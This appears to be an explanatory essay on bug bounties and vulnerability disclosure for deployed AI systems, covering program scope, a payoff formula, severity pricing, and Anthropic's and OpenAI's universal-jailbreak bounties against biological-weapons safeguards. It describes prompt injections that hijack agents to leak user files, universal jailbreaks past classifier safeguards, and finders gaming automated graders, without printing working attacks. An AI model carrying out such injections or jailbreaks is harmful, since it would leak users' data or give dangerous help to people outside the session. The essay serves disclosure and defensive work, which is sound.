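# Bounties and intermediaries for reporting vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems

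## What is a vulnerability report, and what can a finder do with one?

A vulnerability report is a message in which someone outside a company describes a weakness in one of its systems so that the company can repair it. Security researchers and software companies have used such reports for about thirty years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The established practice is for the company to publish an address for reports, review what comes in, repair the weakness, and often pay the finder. Companies that build AI systems have mostly adopted this practice, though it is poorly suited to some of the faults people find in those systems. A person who finds a fault can also do things with it other than report it.

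A company might offer the public a chat assistant that should refuse certain requests, and someone with no connection to the company, the *finder*, might discover an input that makes it answer them. An input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse is a *jailbreak*, and one that works across many forbidden requests is a *universal jailbreak*. *Prompt injection* is a different fault, in which a third party plants text where the system will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the text makes the system act against its user or operator.

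People could disagree about whether the finder has a *vulnerability*, which is a weakness that someone could exploit to cause harm or break a system's security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider word *flaw* for any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without an attacker. The jailbreak is a flaw by that definition, because the company has a policy of refusal and the assistant broke it. It is a vulnerability only if someone could use the answers to cause harm.

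A developer can invite reports through a *bug bounty program*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of specified faults, or through a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, which sets rules for sending reports and promises no payment. Either one normally has a *scope*, which lists the products and kinds of fault the developer accepts reports about, and may include a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or ban finders who test in good faith and within the rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for bounties and disclosure policies at 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found a bounty at 40% of the companies, only a disclosure policy at 16%, only a contact address at 8%, and no public channel at the remaining 36%. Among companies that provide the models themselves, only 8% had no channel, so the finder in the example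 is more likely to have one than the 36% figure suggests.

### From submission to publication

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), divides the handling of an ordinary software vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A bounty adds two steps, checking for duplicates and paying the finder.

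The finder decides what to submit and to whom. The recipient is usually the developer, but it may be an *intermediary*, a body between finder and developer that receives, checks, buys or forwards reports. The work of submitting a report varies a good deal. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and counted 7 fields on the form OpenAI uses at Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

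The next step is *triage*, the first review, in which the developer's staff (or a platform working for them) decide whether the report is valid, new and serious. They need details that a finder may not think to give. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want the model, its version, the access channel and the finder's location, since one model may run in several modes and inside other companies' products. Most forms have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to free text, if they have room for them. A report can also reach the wrong team. OpenAI (2026) splits triage for its Safety Bug Bounty between a safety team and a security team, who may move a report between the safety and security programs.

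A *duplicate* is a valid report of a fault that someone else reported first, and it usually earns nothing. Only the developer can see all the reports, so only the developer can tell whether a report is a duplicate, and the finder has to trust its decision.

During validation, the developer's staff try to reproduce the fault. If they succeed, they decide whether and how to mitigate it. They might retrain the model, add a filter, restrict a feature or leave the system unchanged. Under CERT/CC's scheme, the person who reported the fault confirms the fix. The developer also sets the payment, normally by severity, and decides when in the process to pay it.

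The finder regains some influence through publication. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder first tells those who can fix the fault, then publishes on an agreed schedule. For ordinary software, finders commonly give the developer a fixed period to respond before publishing.

A vulnerability report does not always lead to a fix, as one case from 2025 shows. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel in hosted language models, meaning a leak of information through a by-product of a system's operation rather than through its answers. It was a *transferable flaw*, one that affects the systems of several developers at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats such transfer as a general feature of AI failures. The finders began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had mitigated the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined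 to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. The finders held their paper back until November, then published it while some systems were still unrepaired. No one involved could have compelled the silent providers to act, and the finders' only means of pressure was their choice of when to publish.

### How an AI fault differs from an ordinary bug

An ordinary bug usually recurs when the same version of a program gets the same input, but a language model's output can change from one run to the next. Piao and colleagues found five companies that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI faults. OpenAI instead requires that a prompt injection against its agents work at least 50% of the time. A valid report can still fail this test by chance. If an injection works 60% of the time and the reviewer tries it ten times, there is about a one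 in six chance that fewer than five attempts will succeed. An attacker can keep trying, so even a fault that works 10% of the time may be useful to him.

"Broken" also has no fixed definition. Anyone would agree that a program has failed if it gives one customer's records to another. With the chat assistant, the developer writes the policy that the finder claims to have violated, and can answer that nothing went wrong. In the study by Piao and colleagues, seven companies excluded some AI faults as expected model behavior, and eight excluded some because the finder could show too little impact. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks altogether, and its announcement gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results that do not matter. The same technique could therefore produce a serious finding or a worthless one, depending on what the assistant gives away.

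The third difficulty is that a mitigation may be partial. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the fault, but blocking one jailbreak may leave a reworded version working. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because "fully mitigating [it] may be completely infeasible". Partial mitigation also complicates the earlier steps. If another finder submits the reworded version, the developer has to devise its own rule for whether that is a duplicate or a new fault, which determines who earns the reward.

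Piao and colleagues describe the opposing view that AI faults are not special, because the security property a failure violates matters more than its mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. That seems right for leaks and unauthorized actions, but it helps much less with the finder's jailbreak, where people disagree about whether any such property was involved.

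### The finder's options

The finder can report the fault, publish it, sell it, keep it or ignore it.

A finder who reports a fault can earn money if the developer accepts the report and pays for faults of that kind. The finder can also get some credit if the terms allow them to discuss the fault, and protection if there is a safe harbor. Reporting also takes the most effort of the finder's options. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems they examined accept anonymous reports, so finders generally have to give their names before they know how the developer will react.

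A finder can publish a jailbreak in a few minutes and get credit at once, but will probably lose any bounty and may lose their account. Others can also copy the jailbreak before the developer can respond. Longpre and colleagues write that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and blame this partly on reporting channels that even experienced researchers have trouble finding. Their evidence comes from conversations with researchers rather than a count of posts, so it does not show how many of those people would have reported through a better channel. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) write in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that going public is appropriate in some cases.

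Selling may pay more than a bounty, but it brings no public credit and requires finding a buyer, who may intend harm. The 2020 report presents bounties as a legal alternative to selling but gives no prices for either.

A finder loses nothing at first by keeping the fault secret, and may reasonably hope for a better offer. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Safety Bug Bounty excluded jailbreaks but that it periodically ran private campaigns for certain harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened applications on April 23 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past all five of its test questions on biological safety. Someone who already had a promising jailbreak in March would have done well to wait, if it worked on the new model and OpenAI accepted their application. But while a finder waits, somebody else may report the fault or the developer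 may happen to fix it.

Ignoring the jailbreak takes no effort and carries no risk, and is probably the usual choice for someone who stumbled on it while doing something else.

### What a report is worth

A simple expression brings the money side of reporting together:

$$V = \frac{a \times f \times R}{(1+d)^t} - c$$

Here $V$ is the expected payoff, in dollars, to a finder who has already found the fault. The formula is an illustration, not a fitted model. Each program design choice affects one or more of its terms.

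| Term | Meaning | Design choices that change it |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Chance that the developer accepts the report | Scope, reproducibility threshold, proof of harm required |
| $f$ | Chance of being first, if the report is valid | Number of finders admitted, treatment of duplicates |
| $R$ | Reward | Price list, bonuses |
| $t$ | Wait for payment, in years ($d$ is the finder's yearly discount rate) | Payment at validation or only after a fix |
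| $c$ | Cost of writing the report and answering questions | Length of the form, quality of the guidance |

Some invented numbers show how these terms interact. Suppose the reward is $1,000, the chance of acceptance is 40% and the chance of being first is 60%. The finder waits half a year for the money, discounts at 20% a year, and spends four hours on the report at $50 an hour. The expected reward is then worth about $219 and the report costs $200, which leaves $19. If the chance of acceptance falls to 30%, the finder expects to lose $36. In the original case, a shorter form that saves two hours is worth as much to the finder as raising the reward by about $456, because the finder is certain to save the time but might not receive the reward.

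The terms depend on one another. A report of an easily demonstrated fault has a good chance of being accepted, but other finders are likely to have noticed the fault too. A higher reward can attract more finders, which lowers each one's chance of being first. The *supply elasticity* measures how strongly the number of reports responds to the reward, and equals the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward.

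The expression leaves out credit and legal risk, and the finder will also compare $V$ with what the other options offer. It also leaves out the search, which no longer matters to somebody who already has a jailbreak but does matter to anyone deciding whether to start looking. The search takes hours and may fail. Applicants to OpenAI's 2026 biology program who had not yet found a jailbreak faced this decision. The full prize would go to a single winner, and OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

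### From proposals to programs

The idea of paying people to report AI faults is older than the chat assistants it now mostly concerns. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked, in an appendix of research questions, whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer bounties for faults peculiar to AI, and whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay where the vendor would not or could not, as with free software from universities. A companion passage on disclosure asked whom a finder should notify, how much notice to give, and what "patching" would mean for an AI system. It also raised the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary.

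The 2020 report, from many of the same people, turned the questions into a recommendation that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety. Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them, so complaints ended up in the press and on social media. They listed what a program would have to settle, including pay rates for different severities, a process for judging submissions, timely disclosure and the handling of fixes. They thought a bounty could be worth paying even when no fix was expected soon, because users gain from accurate documentation of a system's limits. They also worried that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance, and that badly specified bounties could draw people into poor work.

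Twitter tried something close to this the following year. Users had complained in October 2020 that the model that cropped pictures on the site did not treat all people equitably, and the company's own assessment confirmed it, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Twitter published the code and invited outsiders to find further harms, in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition. The competition was a short contest rather than a standing offer. It opened on July 30, 2021, and Twitter announced the winners on August 8, awarding $7,000 in total, as Tech Brew (2021) reported. Twitter had already begun to move away from automatic cropping that May, so the competition is weak evidence of how a developer would treat reports about a product it meant to keep.

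Ordinary bounty programs were slow to address AI. The earliest relevant policy change that Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, ten months after the first proposal, when Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. Seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. By then, 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI faults in their policies.

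## Which AI faults do developers accept and pay for?

Nearly all developers whose policies mention AI faults accept reports of unauthorized access to data and unauthorized actions. Most of those that mention jailbreaks refuse reports of them, and only one in seven accepts reports of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. These figures come from the policies that Piao and colleagues collected. They describe what developers promise in writing, which is usually the only information a finder has before sending a report.

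### What the policies cover

Piao and colleagues chose companies from nine categories of AI product on the lists of Gartner, a market research firm, because many companies that advertise AI make little use of it. Grouping the products by company left 264 companies. The team searched for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard file in which a website gives its security contact), on the main bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 documents. The share of companies that mention AI faults is probably lower across the industry than the 18% in the sample, because the sample favors large companies and the team's first look at smaller ones suggests that they have written even less about AI.

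Keyword searches of the 48 policies that mention AI produced 422 short passages, each containing one idea. Two of the team independently coded a random 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). One of them then coded the rest. The policies named particular faults 140 times, 94 times as in scope and 46 times as out of scope. These are the counts for eight of the 18 fault types:

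| Fault named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
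| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The sample is so small that if one of the eight companies that refuse jailbreak reports started accepting them, the share with jailbreaks in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. The figures also reflect only written rules, so a company that lists prompt injection as in scope may still reject most reports of it.

A finder can partly choose which row a report falls into. Suppose an assistant reads an email containing planted text and then sends the user's files to a stranger. The finder could call this a prompt injection, which 10 of 14 policies accept, or unauthorized access to data, which all nine accept. Piao and colleagues found that companies in their sample tend to accept faults they define by the security property at stake, and to refuse faults they define by a technique such as jailbreaking or a result such as a harmful answer.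 The finder should therefore have a better chance if the report opens with the stolen files rather than the injection.

Piao and colleagues also sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies proactive because these companies explain how they treat AI faults. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, describe in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly just add AI to an existing list. The other eight take reports through a form or email address, without payment. OpenAI was one of those eight when the study ended in August 2025.

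The largest group, 115 companies, does not mention AI, but this does not mean they refuse reports of AI faults. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rules about AI faults but still fixed one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Of the 115 companies, 49 use platforms such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose report forms have categories for AI faults whether or not the company has considered them.

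Piao and colleagues call the other 103 companies restrictive, which is slightly misleading because they found no reporting channel for 96 of them. The remaining seven had a channel and explicitly refused AI reports, though one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

### Why developers refuse reports

A developer can fairly reject a report on the grounds that the model is behaving as expected if the developer never promised anything different. This reason is much weaker for rejecting a jailbreak report, because a developer that trains a model to refuse something presumably expects it to refuse.

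Piao and colleagues took their title from a related argument, that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", which they treat as a reason companies give for leaving content safety out of scope. The phrase comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, but Google seems to have meant something else by it. The rules explained (as of March 2025) that Google often shouldn't disable a feature that people can abuse, but should protect it against abuse at scale. The same rules accepted reports of any abuse risk in the services that Google's bounties cover, so Google thought a fault could be worth paying to learn about even if it was inherent to a product.

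Developers who refuse these reports also hear less about the problems that most often reach the public. Piao and colleagues matched 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, with companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about these problems. The database relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overcounts newsworthy failures. Piao and colleagues recommend that developers track these problems through a separate channel, but they don't call for a bounty. That seems right for most wrong or offensive answers, because a developer that already has many examples learns little from another.

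Google has a different reason for refusing jailbreak reports. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. That reasoning fits an insult that only the user sees, but someone who gets instructions for making a weapon endangers people outside the session. OpenAI presumably agrees, because it pays for universal jailbreaks on biological safety in its invitation-only programs.

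Google's first scope table for AI reports (Google, 2023) contains a more useful test. Google refused reports of an AI product doing something harmful that other tools already made possible, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was already online. Under that rule, the developer considers what the fault adds to an attacker's abilities, regardless of where the session took place. The rule takes more work to apply because someone has to search for the answer elsewhere.

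Developers who refuse faults that they cannot reliably reproduce are partly concerned about the cost of triage. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a reviewer who wants at least a 95% chance of seeing it work once needs $n$ attempts, where

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a reviewer needs five attempts if it works half the time and 59 if it works 5% of the time. Making that many attempts is a burden when most reports turn out to be worthless, but the success rate is a poor guide to harm. If an injection works 5% of the time and sits on a web page that 10,000 agents read, it will hijack about 500 of them. A developer could ask for the number of attempts and successes, and consider the success rate together with the number of people an attacker could reach.

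Finders may have trouble producing those numbers, though. As of December 2025, Microsoft's Copilot rules prohibit automated testing that generates significant traffic. The model may also change during testing, so HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run programs, advises postponing non-critical updates during a bounty.

Some developers argue that AI faults have no discrete fix. OpenAI wrote in its Security program's rules on Bugcrowd, as of July 2024, that safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked finders to report them through a separate form so that its staff could use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI evidently wanted the information but declined to pay for it. Even without a complete fix, a developer can restrict a feature or watch for people using the reported technique, so the lack of a fix is a better reason to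 pay less than to pay nothing.

Google's practical objections to paying for jailbreaks are harder to answer. Google pays the first person to report a fault, and its staff say they struggle to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. They also suspect that the supply of jailbreaks may be endless. If so, a developer could pay for a thousand of them and attackers would still have almost as many to choose from as before.

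Under HackerOne's "flag" system, the developer names a forbidden result, such as an image containing blood, and offers a fixed amount for it, perhaps $250, whatever method the finder uses. Nobody then has to decide whether two methods are the same. But the fixed amount doesn't limit the number of reports. If every successful finder could claim the $250, 400 of them would cost the developer $100,000, so it would probably have to close the flag at some point.

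### How the largest developers draw the line

OpenAI has run a bounty for ordinary security faults since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It then opened the Safety Bug Bounty for faults that could cause harm but are not security vulnerabilities. The Security program covers faults that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions. The Safety program covers faults that let users evade a ban, defeat controls against automated use or manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy. It also covers hijacked agents and model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning.

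OpenAI requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time only when a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT Agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI sets no percentage, but the finder must show plausible and material harm. A disallowed action on OpenAI's own website counts only if the agent can perform it at scale.

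OpenAI's Safety program excludes jailbreaks, as its Security program did in 2024. But OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could fix it with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The old objection about fixes has therefore become a condition of payment. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a similar condition for the top reward of $7,500, which requires a severe, consistently reproducible fault and a clear set of recommended mitigations. Recommending mitigations is a lot to ask of an outsider, who cannot see the model's training data or the filters around it.

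Google opened a dedicated AI program in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. The exclusion of prompt injection is surprising, since 10 of the 14 policies in the study that mention it accept it. Google may still pay for the consequences of an injection, such as a leak of someone's data, because the program covers security and abuse issues in its AI products. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) explains that Google's decision to stop accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source program on October 1, 2026 does not affect its other programs, where it now directs finders.

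Microsoft relies more on severity than on lists of techniques. It already rated Copilot faults on a severity scale for AI systems, and in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) it added the scale it uses for its other online services. This is close to the view that AI faults are not special. Under the Copilot rules of December 2025, Microsoft reviews each submission individually but usually pays nothing for a fault that is already public and has already been reported to it.

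As of August 2025, Meta rejected reports of AI faults that finders could not consistently reproduce, and reduced rewards when certain mitigating factors applied. Amazon treated hallucinations as a matter of responsible AI use with no clear security impact. Unlike most of the others, Anthropic asked for reports on any safety concern in Claude, its assistant, and expanded its bounty to cover universal jailbreaks. One developer could therefore pay for a universal jailbreak while another turned away a similar report.

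### How severity becomes a price

Once a developer accepts a report, the reward depends mainly on its severity rating. HackerOne suggests minimum rewards for AI systems that already have some safeguards, and higher rewards for systems that are harder to set up or that people have already tested extensively.

| Severity | Example | Suggested minimum | Harder or well-tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
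| Critical | An attacker uses the assistant to change another user's password | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | An injected prompt changes another user's settings | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | A finder calls restricted internal functions but changes nothing | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | A leaked prompt reveals only non-sensitive information | $200 | $500 |

A small disagreement about severity can cost the finder most of the money. On the lower price list, a report that drops from critical to high loses 60% of its reward, and one that drops from medium to low loses 73%. The ratings are also easy to disagree about. HackerOne's examples include an assistant that reveals hidden system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) under high severity and a leak of the model's original conditioning prompt under low severity, though these could easily be the same text. On a third price list,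 which accompanies the examples, a high-severity report earns $5,000 and a low-severity one earns $500, so the finder's reward depends on whether the developer considers its own instructions sensitive.

Microsoft also adjusts its rewards for the quality of the report. Copilot rewards run from $250 to $30,000. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reports that moderate faults, which had previously earned nothing, became eligible for up to $5,000 in 2025. A poor report of a moderate fault may earn only $250, according to eWeek, and low-severity faults still earn nothing. One of Microsoft's examples of a moderate fault is a way to infer whether a specific record was in a model's training data. The separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open from February 17 to March 18, 2026, had the same reward range but accepted only critical and important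 faults reported by participants in a live event.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that accept AI faults and publish what they pay for them. Twenty use the same prices for AI faults as for ordinary ones. Nine pay more for AI faults than for most ordinary faults of similar severity, and four pay less. None of the 33 offers a higher top reward for AI faults than for ordinary ones.

The top rewards for AI faults can be far lower than those for conventional security faults. Google's AI program pays up to $20,000 according to SecurityWeek, or $30,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The higher figure probably includes bonuses. Google pays up to $250,000 for the most serious Chrome faults and up to $1.5 million for one kind of attack on its Pixel phones, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click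 Pixel Titan M* (2026). OpenAI's Safety program pays up to $7,500, while its Security program pays base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional findings, after the increase described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

This does not prove that developers undervalue AI faults, because phone attacks can be much harder to find. The $1.5 million is for a persistent attack that takes over a phone, including its security chip, without any action by the owner. Very few people could build one, while a person with no training can find a jailbreak by accident. But difficulty cannot fully explain OpenAI's prices, because its GPT-5.5 biology program offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, more than three times the Safety program's maximum. OpenAI seems willing to pay well for a safety fault when it has chosen in advance what to test.

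Finders may soon have better examples to judge prices by. From December 1, 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty program, at least 30 days after the fix, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. If this covers AI reports, finders can see what a successful one looks like. They will learn less about reports that Google rejected or paid little for, which are probably more common.

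### Has wider scope brought more reports?

AI faults still appear to be a small part of the bounty business, judging by total payments. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for faults in AI products by October 2025, SecurityWeek reports, compared with $17 million for faults of all kinds in 2025 alone. The AI total is a poor measure of how many people were looking, because Google excludes the faults that are easiest to find.

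According to unconfirmed secondhand accounts of HackerOne's 2025 report, valid AI reports rose 210% and the number of programs with AI in scope rose 270%. If both figures are right and cover the same period, reports grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and programs to 3.7 times theirs, so the average program received about 16% fewer valid AI reports than before.

The rise in total reports and the fall in reports per program would then not show whether finders had become more or less willing to report. The total could have risen because more programs were inviting reports. The number per program could have fallen because companies that added AI to their scope late in the year had little time to receive any, and companies that joined later may have had smaller AI products with fewer faults to find.

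The number of raw submissions is an even worse measure. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, across all kinds of vulnerabilities, and attributes the increase to finders' use of AI. A developer in that situation could receive several times as many reports and learn about hardly any new faults.

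## How do jailbreak bounties work?

OpenAI (2026) refuses reports of jailbreaks in its public Safety Bug Bounty, but offers $50,000 in a private program for a universal jailbreak related to biological safety. Only people OpenAI has approved can take part in the private program, and OpenAI judges each jailbreak by whether it gets answers to questions OpenAI chose in advance.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why a developer would single out universal jailbreaks. Biosecurity experts told the company that someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would mostly need help over a long period, through many steps that often fail. A jailbreak that extracts one fact is of little use to that person, but one that works every time lets them consult the model throughout the project. Anthropic also hopes that a reward will persuade people to report jailbreaks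 they would otherwise keep to themselves, sell or share.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a simple model of a project with many steps, in which an attacker with a fairly good jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real figure would be higher, since an attacker can ask again, but the model shows why a jailbreak that gets answers to six questions in ten is much less dangerous than one that gets answers to all ten.

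### How a set of questions defines success

Anthropic's first large test, which Sharma and colleagues describe, had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company put the questions to a version of its model that had no training to refuse, and used the answers to write a checklist of the information that a full answer contains. When a finder submitted a jailbreak, another model scored the answers it produced against the checklists. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the unrestricted model's answers did on average. If $s_i$ is the score of the finder's answer to question $i$ and $h_i$ is the unrestricted model's average score, the number of questions answered is

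$$K = \#\{\,i : s_i \ge 0.5\,h_i\,\}$$

and the jailbreak is universal if $K$ equals the number of questions.

This procedure resolves in advance most of the difficulties in judging an ordinary jailbreak report. The developer has already said which answers the model must not give, so it can't respond that the model behaved as expected, and no one has to estimate the harm from scratch for each report.

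The verdict still depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Nine reports in Anthropic's test answered more than six questions at the 50% threshold, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five. The choice of questions matters just as much, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. If the rules require an answer to every question, a developer could, perhaps unintentionally, make its prize almost impossible to win by adding one very hard question.

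Finders also learn to exploit the scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly did this rather than exploit the safeguard, and that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores implied. This is a common problem when people are paid for a measurable result. A developer can reduce it by having experts read the best submissions, though this takes some time and makes grading somewhat less consistent.

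### Anthropic's program from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. It already had an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

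The safeguard was an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Sharma and colleagues report that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each.

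These finders submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the reward rose with the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of that went to people who filled in surveys about their hours.

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons and no prize. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration over a week. The count seems to include only people who passed the first question, so more may have tried.

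Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two entrants each used several jailbreaks. The prizes may have contributed to the late successes, but the entrants had also had more time to learn the system.

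Anthropic's automatic grader made some mistakes during the demonstration. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Even one wrong result could still cost somebody $20,000 when only the first success earns the prize, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

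In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Later that month, it moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with the stronger safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later versions of the safeguard, each tested with eight questions. A jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them.

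| Version of the safeguard | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version, and 100 hours on the one that beat the whole-exchange classifier. The oldest version looks weaker than the rest, but there were too few discoveries to rank the others. One more discovery against the production version would have doubled its discovery rate to about 0.010 per thousand queries, slightly higher than the rates for the two versions before it.

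Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms as of March 16, 2026. The program is now permanent and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Applicants who pass Anthropic's review get the test questions and free access to a copy of its latest safeguarded model, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The program has four goals: finding universal jailbreaks, assessing the safeguards continuously, testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks, and encouraging people to use one legitimate channel to report jailbreaks that are already public.

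The reward rule fits poorly with the last goal. Someone who sees a universal jailbreak on a forum can help Anthropic by reporting it quickly, since the company aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of learning about one. But the published maximum reward is for a "novel" jailbreak, and Anthropic lists no reward for one that is already public. Anthropic began accepting reports of jailbreaks from public forums in May 2025, and it also hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. A modest fixed payment to the first person who reports a working public jailbreak would serve the stated goal better than an invitation-only program does. Anthropic would have to stop people from posting their own jailbreaks and then reporting them for the payment.

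### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's program began in July 2025, when the company invited applications to test ChatGPT agent (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5, with testing from September 16 (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). The target was a single prompt that would make the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Requiring a new conversation makes an attempt easier for OpenAI to repeat and restricts the main prize to jailbreaks that a stranger could copy and use immediately, which are probably the most dangerous kind.

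| Model | Questions | Reward for one universal jailbreak | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 10 | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 5 | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 in July | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Not published | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

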